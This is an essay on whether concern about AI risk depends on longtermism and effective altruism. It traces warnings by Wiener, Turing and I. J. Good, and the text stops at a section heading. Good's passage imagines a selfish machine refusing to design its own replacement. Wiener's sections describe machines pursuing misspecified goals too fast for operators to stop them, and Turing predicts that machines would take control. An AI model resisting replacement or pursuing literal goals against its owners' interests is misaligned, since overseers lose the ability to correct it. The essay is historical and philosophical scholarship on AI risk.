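# Warnings about machine intelligence that owe nothing to effective altruism or longtermism

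## What would it mean for AI risk concern to depend on longtermism?

AI risk is the possibility that machines more capable than people escape human control and do irreversible harm, up to human extinction. The worry is nearly as old as the electronic computer. The mathematicians Norbert Wiener, Alan Turing and I. J. Good all wrote about machines surpassing their makers in the 1950s and 1960s. But much of the later research developed among people who belong to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, or who hold longtermism, the moral view that improving the long-run future is a key priority. Both names date from 2011 or later.

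People still dispute whether concern about AI risk depends on longtermism. One side claims it never did, but that claim can mean at least four different things, and evidence that settles whether it is true in one sense may have no bearing on another.

### Two names and their dates

MacAskill (2019) writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people involved in setting up a new charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, settled on the term "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011. The following March, the blogger jefftk listed eight names still in circulation in *A Name for a Movement?* and leaned towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". He added in February 2013 that the community seemed to have standardised on "Effective Altruism". Peter Singer and MacAskill each published a book arguing for the idea in 2015, though Singer's views on how much people ought to give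 were already decades old.

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the seventeen, defines effective altruism as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and acting on the findings. As a working assumption, he takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. He insists that effective altruism is a project that makes no moral claim, so that people with very different moral views can take part.

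The arguments for longtermism are older than its name. MacAskill proposed the word in October 2017, and first defined it as the view that the most important thing about our actions today is how they affect the very long-run future. He later decided that the word should mean something milder, and by 2021 he was using it for the view that improving the long-run future is one key moral priority, not necessarily the chief one. The stricter view became "strong longtermism". In a text from 2018, the word could therefore have either meaning.

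Greaves and MacAskill (2019) formally defended the strong view in *The case for strong longtermism*. Their revised paper, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), says that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to best overall is also close to best for the far future, and brings much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. The "far future" is everything after some distant date, and they suggest a hundred years from now. The argument also requires that wellbeing not count for less merely because it comes later. They concede that it fails with even a modest annual discount.

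They name two forerunners. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians should put all their effort into raising the chance that humanity eventually settles space. Beckstead (2013) defended the thesis stated in the title of his doctoral dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. So people were arguing for strong longtermism in print at least four years before the word existed, and arguably fourteen.

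A person can be an effective altruist without being a longtermist. MacAskill credits the movement with protecting 6.5 million children from malaria in 2016 and sparing 360 million hens from cages, and a donor could fund all of that without considering the far future. People can also hold longtermist views without belonging to the movement. McMahan (1986), an essay on nuclear deterrence written a quarter of a century before effective altruism had a name, defended the assumption that ensuring the existence of future generations is of the utmost moral importance. Longtermism is also distinct from worry about extinction. When MacAskill was looking for a new name for the philosophy, people had been using the label "interested in existential risk reduction". He thought it a bad label, partly because someone might consider extinction this century likely enough, and preventable enough, to be worth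 fighting for the sake of people already alive.

### One disaster, counted two ways

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if it killed few people. Extinction is the simpler case and shows most clearly what the moral disagreement is about.

Suppose an event kills everyone alive, about 8 billion people. Counting the deaths alone, the loss is 8 billion lives cut short. Now add everyone who would have been born later. The most cautious of the estimates that Greaves and MacAskill use has humanity staying on Earth and lasting about as long as mammal species tend to:

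10,000 centuries × 10 billion lives per century = 100 trillion lives

That means that for each person the event kills, 12,500 others never live. The main estimate, which includes some chance of space settlement and of conscious digital minds, is ten billion times larger.

"Astronomical stakes" is the argument that extinction is bad above all because of this second number. (The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* uses the similar phrase "astronomical waste" strictly, for the loss from settling the universe slowly, but many writers use it for the loss from never settling it.) The second number also changes how disasters compare. An event that kills 99 percent of people leaves 80 million survivors, and counting only deaths, killing them too makes the disaster about one percent worse. If the survivors would have rebuilt, killing them also prevents the 100 trillion future lives, so nearly all of the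 loss comes from killing the last one percent. The British philosopher Derek Parfit closed his best-known book, *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with a comparison of this kind.

The second number counts on the impersonal view, because more good lives make the world better, whoever lives them. The person-affecting view excludes it. As Parfit states that view, this part of morality concerns only "what would be good or bad for those people whom our acts affect", and nobody is worse off for never having existed. Jan Narveson, whose position Parfit was describing, held that making existing people happy is good for them, but that creating happy people is morally neutral.

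The event in the example involves both kinds of loss, since everyone in it dies. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, separated them with a case in which people discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses to do so, they live out their long lives, and then human history ends. On a strict person-affecting view nothing has gone wrong, because the outcome is worse for no one. Parfit called the principles behind that verdict "deeply mistaken" but granted that they are not obviously mistaken.

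His main objection was the non-identity problem. Suppose a society picks a cheap energy policy that kills a great many people several centuries later. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations the people alive are not the ones who would otherwise have lived. The victims would never have existed under a safer policy, and their lives before the disaster were worth living, so the policy is not worse for any of them. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives no grounds for objecting to it, which most people find very hard to accept.

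In its simplest form, the impersonal view implies that some vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller population of people who live extremely well. Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and philosophers have not agreed on how to avoid it. Some philosophers even think the absence of future generations counts in favor of extinction. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, Roberts (2025) sets out this antinatalist position, on which causing extinction could be obligatory even if the people it prevented from existing would have been happy.

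A person-affecting theorist would still find killing everyone alive unacceptable, because eight billion existing people would lose their lives. The two views disagree about how much worse extinction is than those deaths alone.

Unlike extinction, some AI catastrophes would leave a future with people in it. Greaves and MacAskill describe a machine, or a dictator equipped with one, that takes permanent control of a large and long-lasting civilisation. Someone who thinks that uncreated lives are no loss can still care how well people live under that regime, even ten thousand years from now. (The strictest person-affecting theorists cannot, because they refuse to compare futures that contain different people. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes such theories implausible.) An argument about AI can therefore do without the impersonal view and still rest entirely on longtermism.

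### Four ways to depend

**Dependence of grounds** means that the case for concern about AI logically requires a longtermist premise. An argument for worrying about AI does not depend on longtermism in this sense if its conclusion still follows without anything that gives weight to people living more than a century from now. Such an argument can therefore rest on fear for one's children, or even for people who will be born in 2060.

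An author counts as evidence against this kind of dependence if they worried that machines would kill living people or take away their power to run their own affairs, and as evidence for it if they became alarmed only by multiplying a small probability by trillions of future lives. Many texts will be harder to classify. A writer who warns of "the end of mankind" without explaining what would be bad about it may have been thinking of the deaths, the lost future or both. A single argument that remains sound without longtermist premises would show that concern can be justified without longtermism, but not that any particular person's concern is independent of it.

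**Dependence of origin** is the historical claim that concern about AI risk first arose from longtermist or effective altruist thinking. Dated documents are direct evidence for or against it. Greaves and MacAskill, who have no reason to play down their own school's part, trace the idea that advanced AI could be a turning point in history to Turing in 1951 and Good in 1966. A turning point need not be a danger, however, so the claim of independent origin also depends on whether the early texts contain warnings, and whether those warnings rest on arguments about the far future.

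**Dependence of institutions** concerns who built the field. The evidence covers money, jobs and founders, and some of it plainly favours dependence. MacAskill says effective altruists gave "significant impetus and support" to making technical AI safety a mainstream area of machine learning research. Greaves and MacAskill wrote in 2021 that only one major foundation, the Open Philanthropy Project, had made the issue a key focus, at under $30 million a year. MacAskill describes that organisation as advising a foundation committed to effective altruist principles.

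The same people also appear in several organisations. *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (Muehlhauser, 2013), an interview on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, introduces Beckstead as a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former director of research at the giving organisation Giving What We Can, and a new research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Evidence against dependence would be laboratories, grants or research programmes that started without such people, or would have started anyway, though any judgement about what would have happened is partly guesswork. The funders' motives also matter. An effective altruist who funds AI safety to protect people now living makes the field depend on effective altruism but not on longtermism.

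**Dependence of priority** concerns how AI risk ranks against other problems. AI risk might deserve concern on anyone's view, yet outrank malaria or justify great sacrifices only if one counts far-future lives. Beckstead made roughly this distinction in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, a plan for his dissertation. He wrote that reducing existential risk becomes the top global priority on the ethical assumptions he favoured, but that causes such as health in poor countries become more pressing if one relaxes those assumptions significantly.

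Greaves and MacAskill's figures show how counting future lives can change the ranking of causes. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction this century at 0.1 percent, which they consider highly conservative, and suppose that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would avert one in a hundred such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the probability of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If 100 trillion future lives are at stake, that saves 100 lives in expectation. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 of a life, so spending on AI safety saves about 4,000 times as many.

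If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, the $100 spent on AI safety is worth 0.008 of a life, about a third of what it would achieve if spent on bednets. But if the risk is 1 percent, the bottom of the range that Greaves and MacAskill attribute to expert judgement, AI safety does about three times better than bednets. They admit that no hard quantitative evidence guides such estimates, so we can't tell from these calculations which cause deserves the money. Without the far future, the ranking depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is and how much spending can do about it. With the far future included, AI safety would come out ahead even if those estimates were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

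### The trouble with dates

The quickest defence of the claim is that Turing was writing in 1951 and nobody used the word "longtermism" until 2017, so his warning could not have depended on it.

The early dates of these warnings help show who raised the concern first. They show much less about the reasons for it, because people can reason from the far future without having a word for it. McMahan did so in 1986, about nuclear weapons, and Bostrom did in 2003. If an early writer on machines had argued that their danger lay in all the generations who would never be born, that writer would have been a longtermist before the word existed. We can therefore tell whether a warning depends on longtermism only from the reasons it gives.

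Dates also don't show whether one idea came from another. The term "effective altruism" is an example. Goranson (2023) pointed out in *effective altruism*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that the economist John Ermisch had used the phrase repeatedly in a 2003 book on the economics of the family, but this doesn't make Ermisch a founder of the movement. A less clear case dates from January 2003, when a contributor to SL4, a wiki concerned with the technological singularity, used the phrase to recommend work on the singularity over giving to an AIDS charity. Some of the movement's later members may have read that circle's writings, or they may have come up with the phrase independently.

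Early warnings about machines raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. A mathematician could have seen the danger clearly in 1960 and given excellent reasons that had nothing to do with the far future, but gone unread by everyone who later built the field. The concern would then have arisen again independently, this time from longtermism, and the people who founded the institutions would have taken their reasons from there. Ruling that out would require citations, correspondence, or later researchers' testimony about what they had read and when.

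## What did Norbert Wiener warn about, and why did he think it mattered?

Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living beings. Its central idea is feedback, as when a homing torpedo senses where its target is, corrects its course, and senses again. As Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, cybernetics treats a person's deliberate movements as the same kind of process. Wiener thought about human control of machines in this way too. A supervisor watches what the machine does and steps in when it goes wrong, which works only if they notice the trouble in time.

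According to Bynum's *Norbert Wiener's Vision*, Wiener and several colleagues developed cybernetics during the Second World War while designing a new kind of anti-aircraft cannon. After the war he turned against secret military work, and in a letter published in 1947 he refused to help with missile research. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes his 1956 autobiography, in which he describes moving "from a position of the greatest secrecy to a position of the greatest publicity". He had come to think that his first duty might be to tell people about work that could harm society.

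### Factories without workers

Wiener's early warnings were largely about jobs. In a passage of *Cybernetics* (1948), which Radical Notes reprinted as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he said trade union officials were totally unprepared for questions that "concern the very existence of labor". He also admitted that the scientists who had created the new field were in a "not very comfortable" moral position.

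Two years later, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener predicted "an abrupt and final cessation" of the demand for purely repetitive factory labour. He expected farm labourers to feel less pressure, because they work over large areas and must deal with changing crops and weather. He also hoped that machines would free people from drudgery.

Wiener thought that whether automation turned out well would depend on how employers valued people. He wrote an essay on this in 1949 for the *New York Times*, which never printed it. The journalist John Markoff later quoted its prediction of "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if owners used the new machines while valuing people as the existing factory system did. In the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a short book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener wrote that unemployment from automation was no longer conjectural. Hong reports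 that American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 within ten years.

The 1949 essay also contains an early form of the idea AI researchers now remember him for. Citing old fables about bottled genies, he wrote that machines would do "what we ask them to do and not what we ought to ask", as Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* recounts. But at this stage he didn't think the machines themselves were much of a threat. In a 1952 paper on automatic machinery, he wrote that they had no independent will and that the danger came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel (1981), a commentary on that paper by Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM, attributes this view to Wiener's belief that computers would always be far more limited than brains. By the end of the 1950s, Samuel's own work had given Wiener a reason to worry.

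### Why supervision can come too late

Wiener gave a lecture on automation to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959, and *Science* published a version the following May. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejects "in its entirety" the attitude that a machine must always remain subject to its makers, who can interfere with it or change its policy whenever they like. People based this attitude on the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in.

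Wiener argued that machines "can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers", and that this can make them both effective and dangerous. He thought this could happen without machines being more intelligent than people. He granted that the brain was far better than any machine at the higher levels of reasoning, and expected it to keep some advantage for a long time. But machines already did certain tasks much faster and more precisely than people could.

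He also granted that people might eventually be able to understand anything a machine does. But if a machine finishes its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, criticism of it can be correct and still come too late to change anything. Wiener compared this to driving a car. By the time the driver reacts to what he sees, the car may already have run into a wall.

Wiener used game-playing programs to show that machines could surpass their designers. In a simple game such as tic-tac-toe, a programmer can work out the best reply to every move in advance. Nobody had done this for checkers (draughts), chess, war or business, so people who were good at them relied on experience. Wiener's example was Admiral Nelson, who knew that the continental navies were inexperienced and took risks that would have been foolish against an equal opponent. A machine also needs experience to play such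 games well, and what it learns depends on past games as well as on what its programmer knew.

The simplest game-playing program scores each legal move. It might measure how many squares the move would command, how freely the pieces could move afterwards, and how many pieces would be left. The program multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight, adds the results and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also uses past games to adjust the weights, favouring whatever tended to go with winning.

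In *God and Golem*, Wiener gives 9:4:4 and 10:3:2 as two possible sets of weights for command, mobility and number of pieces. Suppose that a program has to choose between two moves:

| | Command | Mobility | Pieces | Score at 9:4:4 | Score at 10:3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31 | 33 |
| Move B | 1 | 3 | 3 | 33 | 25 |

The program plays B with the first set of weights, but it plays A if it has learned the second set, even though no programmer told it to prefer A.

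Samuel had written a checkers program that learned from experience. Wiener reported that programs like it could beat the person who programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) gave a lower figure of 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. The program started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of factors that might matter. The list didn't specify how much each factor mattered or whether it helped or hurt.

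Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is an exaggeration if "control" means being able to turn the machine off, which Samuel could do at any time, but it is fair if "control" means predicting what the machine will do. Wiener argued in *God and Golem* that Samuel would have beaten the program easily if he had foreseen all of its new habits. He also admitted that Samuel was no expert at checkers and could beat the program again after more instruction and practice.

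Wiener worried that machines would surprise their designers, as they had at checkers, when the stakes were higher. He saw no foreseeable limit to how many levels of learning engineers could build into machines. Some of his friends expected a program to play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make a prediction.

### The purpose put into the machine

The most serious case in the 1960 article is nuclear war. Wiener thought it quite possible that people would use learning machines to program the launch of nuclear weapons. A learning machine needs a record of past games, but enough nuclear wars to train one "would probably see humanity already wiped out", and weapons change so quickly that the lessons would be out of date anyway. The programmers would therefore have to train the machine on war games, and a war game needs rules for deciding who has won.

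Wiener thought that if those rules don't match what the country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices every interest its owners have, "even that of national survival". Suppose the rules award one point for each enemy missile base destroyed, subtract one for each base lost, and ignore cities. A plan that destroys 100 enemy bases and loses 90 scores 10 points, even if every city in the country burns. A ceasefire scores zero, so a machine that follows the rules perfectly chooses the first plan.

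Wiener's other example is an automatic bottle factory. Its owner programs it for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because, by the time he learns he should have stopped six months earlier, it has made an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell. If, for example, the factory makes a million bottles a month at 5 cents each and customers buy 600,000, it adds $20,000 worth of unsold bottles every month. That is a small problem if the owner notices after one month, but after six months he has $120,000 worth. He wanted profit but programmed the factory to maximize production, and the difference didn't matter as long as the bottles were selling.

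Wiener found the same pattern in old tales of magic and in a more modern horror story, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw". In that story a father uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards a man from the factory where his son works arrives to say that the son has died in the machinery and that the company is offering the family £200 as consolation. The father never said that he didn't want the money if his son had to die for it. In *God and Golem*, Wiener wrote that the danger of magic seems to lie in its being "singularly literal-minded".

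Wiener concluded from these cases that if we use a machine we can't efficiently interfere with once it has started, we should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Later writers quote this conclusion more than any other he drew. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of AI's large-scale risks to society, credits Wiener with tying the danger to the difficulty of matching that purpose to what people actually prefer. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has also used the passage in his own case for concern.

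The disasters Wiener describes happen when a machine has the wrong purpose and acts too fast for anyone to find out in time. If the machine is slow, a wrong purpose is mostly a nuisance because someone will notice and correct it, and speed is no trouble if the purpose is exactly right.

Wiener warned that an off switch isn't enough to prevent harm, because an operator who can stop a machine may not know that it needs stopping. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who can't stand up because he can't sense what position his body is in.

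The bottle factory is the weaker of the two examples. An owner who checked the warehouse every month would stop production in time, and other owners would learn from a single bankruptcy to check theirs. Countries can't learn this way if the first mistake is a nuclear war. Wiener's argument is therefore weaker for much of ordinary business, where damage is slow and can be reversed, and strongest where damage is both quick and irreversible.

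### Slaves, masters and Samuel Butler

In both of those examples the machine is completely obedient. Wiener also worried about machines that would come to dominate their owners, and he explained this danger with a paradox about slavery. A slaveholder wants a slave who is both subservient and intelligent enough to be useful, but Wiener argued that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He imagined a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a less intelligent Roman, and thought the slave must often have dominated his master's actions instead of obeying his wishes.

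Wiener took it for granted that slavery is bad because it is cruel. He argued that it is also self-contradictory, and that people who want intelligent machines to serve them face the same contradiction. He made a similar remark about slaves in *Dimensions of Mind*, conference proceedings from the same year, as *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) notes.

As machines became more capable, Wiener wrote, the catastrophe that Samuel Butler had foreseen came "nearer and nearer". Butler, an English writer, had applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines in "Darwin among the Machines" (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He suggested that machines were evolving so quickly that they would eventually rule over people, and he called for their destruction. He returned to the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel about a country that has given up its machinery. According to Time's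 *The Mind in the Machine*, the citizens abandon their inventions in a museum because they believe the machines would swallow their souls. Alan Turing had also mentioned Butler, in 1951.

Wiener thought people had dismissed Butler too easily. The machines of Butler's day had only power, but those of 1960 also had "a certain degree of thinking and communication", so the old reasons for ignoring him no longer applied.

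The comparison with slavery has a gap, however. A Greek slave had wishes of his own and could take advantage of his master's dependence on him, but Wiener doesn't explain where a machine would get such wishes. A weaker version of the argument doesn't require the machine to have any. The Roman might have followed his slave's advice simply because he couldn't judge it, and an owner who can't follow a machine's reasoning is in much the same position.

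### Who gets the blame

In *God and Golem*, Wiener also considered why people might want to hand decisions over to machines. He called some engineers and managers "gadget worshipers" because they are impatient with how unreliable and unpredictable people are. To them, a machine is the perfect subordinate because it is quick and efficient, it never talks back, and nobody has to consider its feelings.

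Wiener suspected that such people often also want to avoid personal responsibility for a terrible decision, although this motive is harder to prove. They can blame a machine that they don't fully understand. He thought this was an old habit, seen when shipwrecked sailors draw lots to decide whom to eat first, or when a firing squad is given some blank cartridges. Adolf Eichmann relied on the same excuse when he was tried in Jerusalem for his part in the Holocaust. Wiener expected the official who pushes the button in "the next (and last) atomic war" to ease his conscience in the same way.

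Wiener regarded it as a sin to use automation for selfish profit or to start a nuclear war, and proposed calling it sorcery, or simony, after the old offence of buying and selling church offices. He didn't want research to stop, because he thought studying how to make automata was a legitimate use of human curiosity, which should have no fixed limits. But he thought people were wrong to expect machines to spare them the effort of thinking. The Marginalian (2019) quotes a passage from the book in which he wrote that the future would be a demanding struggle against the limits of our own intelligence, and that nobody should expect "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves waiting on them.

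### Arthur Samuel's reply

Wiener's 1960 warnings made headlines. Felicia Lamport wrote in a comic poem of 1961, which Hong quotes, that scientists feared the machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners". Samuel had already published a refutation in *Science* on 16 September 1960, four months after Wiener's article.

Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", doesn't work by magic and has no will. He added, in a line quoted by Pessimists Archive, that, "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". He also argued, according to Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, that when a machine seems to have an intention, the intention is really the programmer's. In his view, either the programmer specified it in advance, or it is a "subsidiary" intention that follows from other intentions and rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed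 had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

This is a good reply to the slave paradox. If a machine has no wishes of its own, we need some other explanation of why it would defy its owner, and Wiener doesn't give one. But the war machine and the bottle factory can go wrong without wills of their own. In both cases people specify the purpose in advance, as Samuel says, and the purpose is wrong. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions even helps to explain the war machine, because the programmers ask for a win on points and the sacrifice of the cities follows from the rules.

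The claim that nothing comes out which has not been put in could mean that everything a machine does follows from its program and its data. Wiener accepted that, and in *God and Golem* he agreed that the machine's unexpected intelligence had, "in one sense", been built into it. The claim could also mean that the programmer has foreseen everything the machine will do, but Samuel's checkers program is a counterexample, since it learned to play better than he did. To meet Wiener's warning, Samuel would have to show that programmers can foresee the harmful results, or at least catch them in time, and he can't show this just by pointing out that the results follow from the program.

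Samuel stuck to his position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), calling AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In his 1981 commentary, long after Wiener's death, he accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and judged that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. He also complained that people who shared Wiener's later outlook were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

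Wiener and Samuel agreed more on this last point than Samuel's tone suggests. Giving a machine the wrong purpose is a human failing, and Wiener himself had blamed human stupidity in 1952. Their real disagreement was about whether people would catch their mistakes in time.

By 1981 Samuel could point to some evidence on his side. No computer had started a war, and computers had displaced fewer office workers than one might have expected, because a growing economy kept needing more data processing. This counts against Wiener's more alarming predictions about jobs, but it hardly tests his main argument, which is about machines that do irreversible damage faster than people can check them. We can't infer how such machines would behave from a good record with machines that people could still check.

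### What Wiener was afraid of losing

Wiener's moral reasons vary with the danger. In his writing on factories, he was concerned with how employers treat their workers. He thought the war machine threatened a country's survival and "every interest we have at heart", and the slave paradox concerns people's control over their own affairs. He objected to gadget worshipers because they dodged responsibility and used great powers for base purposes. Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept all of these reasons. The 1960 article never argues that a disaster would be worse because of the people it prevented from being born.

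That article comes closest to longtermism in its last section, where Wiener discusses the slow development of science. He writes that fifty years in that process are like a day in the life of an individual, so a scientist can see only a small part of where the work is going. He concludes that scientists must use their imaginations to work out where new powers may lead, and shouldn't assume that the fastest progress is always best. Wiener is concerned about the future here, but he doesn't say that the far future matters more than the present, or that it matters because so many people will live in it.

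Most of Wiener's fears, such as unemployment, bankruptcy and managers who blame their computers, had nothing to do with extinction. Even the machine that fights a nuclear war wins at the cost of *national* survival. Hong summarises this as a victory at the cost of "human survival", which makes Wiener sound closer to present-day writers on AI than he was.

Wiener thought that nuclear war could end humanity. His remark about humanity being "already wiped out" shows this, although he was only explaining why programmers could never train a machine on real wars. In *God and Golem* he writes sarcastically of "burning the earth clean" for a less undependable order of things, and suggests that people may already be using formal war games to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The danger he describes is nuclear war, which a badly instructed machine might help to start. He doesn't say in either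 passage whether the end of humanity would be bad because of the deaths or because of the lost future.

Two other warnings are harder to classify. According to Pessimists Archive, Wiener ends the unpublished 1949 essay by saying that we can live well with the help of machines or we can be "arrogant and die". He could mean the whole species or a single reckless society. Butler's catastrophe, in which machines dominate mankind, would count as an existential risk if it were permanent. But Wiener doesn't say in the 1960 article how long the domination would last or what life under it would be like.

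## What did Alan Turing and I. J. Good predict, and was it a warning?

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid out the basic principles of computing, and the statistician I. J. Good worked together at Bletchley Park, where Britain broke German codes during the Second World War. They were already discussing intelligent machines and automatic chess players there, Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book about the dangers of AI. Both men later predicted that machines would overtake people.

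A prediction becomes a warning when its author thinks the outcome might be bad and wants people to do something about it. Turing offered almost no advice. Good offered some, but for most of his career he also wanted people to build the machine as soon as possible.

### Turing on the radio

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) argued against the common claim that a machine can't think for you. He gave the lecture on *The '51 Society*, a BBC programme made in Manchester on which a panel discussed a guest's talk. The regular panellists included the philosopher Michael Polanyi and the mathematician Max Newman, who, like Turing, had been at Bletchley Park.

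Turing described how machines might learn from experience. He thought that once they had started, they probably "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, quotes his conclusion: "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon* for an account of how this might happen.

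Turing predicted the takeover bluntly, but he didn't say it would be a disaster or suggest how to prevent it. He expected intellectuals to oppose such machines for fear of losing their jobs, but thought they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were telling them.

He said more about the danger in *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951), a talk broadcast on 15 May 1951 on the Third Programme, the BBC's most highbrow network, which had about 1 percent of the BBC's radio audience in 1949. Most of the talk is about whether a computer could imitate a brain. Turing argued that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with enough storage and speed and the right program it can give the same answers as any other calculating machine. If a brain is a machine whose behaviour someone could in principle calculate, a computer could imitate it too. He thought this would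 probably take a computer at least a hundred times as large as the one at Manchester, and a program that nobody yet knew how to write. He expected that by the end of the century people would find it extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a person's.

Turing also anticipated the quarrel between Wiener and Samuel by nine years. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but he saw no reason to assume that they know what the consequences will be. People don't have to understand germination for the seeds they plant to grow.

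Turing discussed the danger near the end, after moving from the rational arguments against thinking machines to what he called the irrational ones. He said that many people dislike the idea, and he could see why. A machine might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people kept it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, they would "as a species, feel greatly humbled". Turing compared this with the possibility that pigs or rats might supersede us. He said people don't worry about that because they feel it won't happen for several million years, if ever. Thinking machines, if they came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which he called "remote but not astronomically remote".

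Speakers on this subject usually ended by reassuring people that machines could never do certain human things, such as write good English or smoke a pipe. Turing said he could offer no such comfort, because he believed that "no such bounds can be set". He still favoured trying to build a thinking machine, because the attempt would help people find out how they think. His only advice was that he hoped nobody would put much effort into giving machines human bodies, because he thought the results would be as unpleasant as artificial flowers.

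Turing spoke of a danger that "can give us anxiety", but he asked nobody to do anything about it. The harm he named was humiliation. His friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of an earlier paper on machine intelligence aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle, and the broadcast has some of the same humour. His mother's recollections, in *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery* (2012), suggest that people heard the talk mainly as an argument that machines could think. She wrote that, as far as she knew, listeners generally agreed he had put his case very clearly.

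Later readers have made Turing sound more alarmed. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) calls the passage a "warning" and quotes it without the comparison to pigs and rats, the thousand-year timescale or the word "remote". The shortened quotation goes straight from our feeling humbled to a "new danger" that gives us anxiety.

Turing's thousand-year time frame doesn't make him a longtermist, even though most of it counts as the far future for Greaves and MacAskill. He mentioned it to show that the danger from machines was much closer than the danger from pigs, and he never claimed that the danger mattered more because of the people who would live later.

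### Good's explosion

Good went further than Turing by explaining how machines might pull ahead so quickly and what could happen to people when they did. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a research report for IBM, Good (1959) predicted that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". (The perceptron was an early artificial neural network.) People would hand all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer have to work. The result would be either "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Good wrote that "the important thing" would be "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

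Good identified a danger and proposed a remedy in a few sentences, so this is a warning. It dates from June 1959, six months before Wiener's lecture on automation, and both men thought the problem lay in the purpose people give the machine. But Wiener explained how easily people specify a purpose they don't want, while Good only tells them in this passage to specify a good one. Good also doesn't explain why extermination would be bad, though most of his readers would surely have considered the deaths of everyone alive reason enough.

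Barrat traces the idea to Good's evaluation of the perceptron for IBM, which he dates to 1960, and to talks Good gave two years later. The 1959 report shows that the idea is older. In a note to a later essay, Good also cited his contribution to the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcasts.

That later essay, Good (1962) in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, is much more cheerful. Good argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, but only about a million of those years involved human forms, so most of the work was done by the time lizards appeared. A machine with a baby's intelligence might cost many times more than the lizard machine, and "a further small percentage increase in cost" would produce a baby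 Newton. People could then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. After that, science would develop "far faster than has ever occurred before".

Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. According to a later review of such forecasts (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he estimated the cost at about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. He thought it would be "cheap at the price".

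Good expected the machines to cause overpopulation by curing diseases, and the robots they designed to put people out of work. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, though he thought people could get round this by letting it improve itself instead. Separate machines might also come into conflict, so he wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built a machine before that, the two machines would presumably meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves together.

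Good said that the machines' advice would be useful if they were "properly 'motivated'". Some people objected that a machine can't be motivated because it feels no pleasure or pain. He replied that perhaps it could, and that in any case a homing missile already behaves as if it had a motive. This partly fills the gap in Wiener's comparison with slaves, because a machine that behaves as if it wanted something can get in people's way whether or not it has feelings.

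### The argument of 1965

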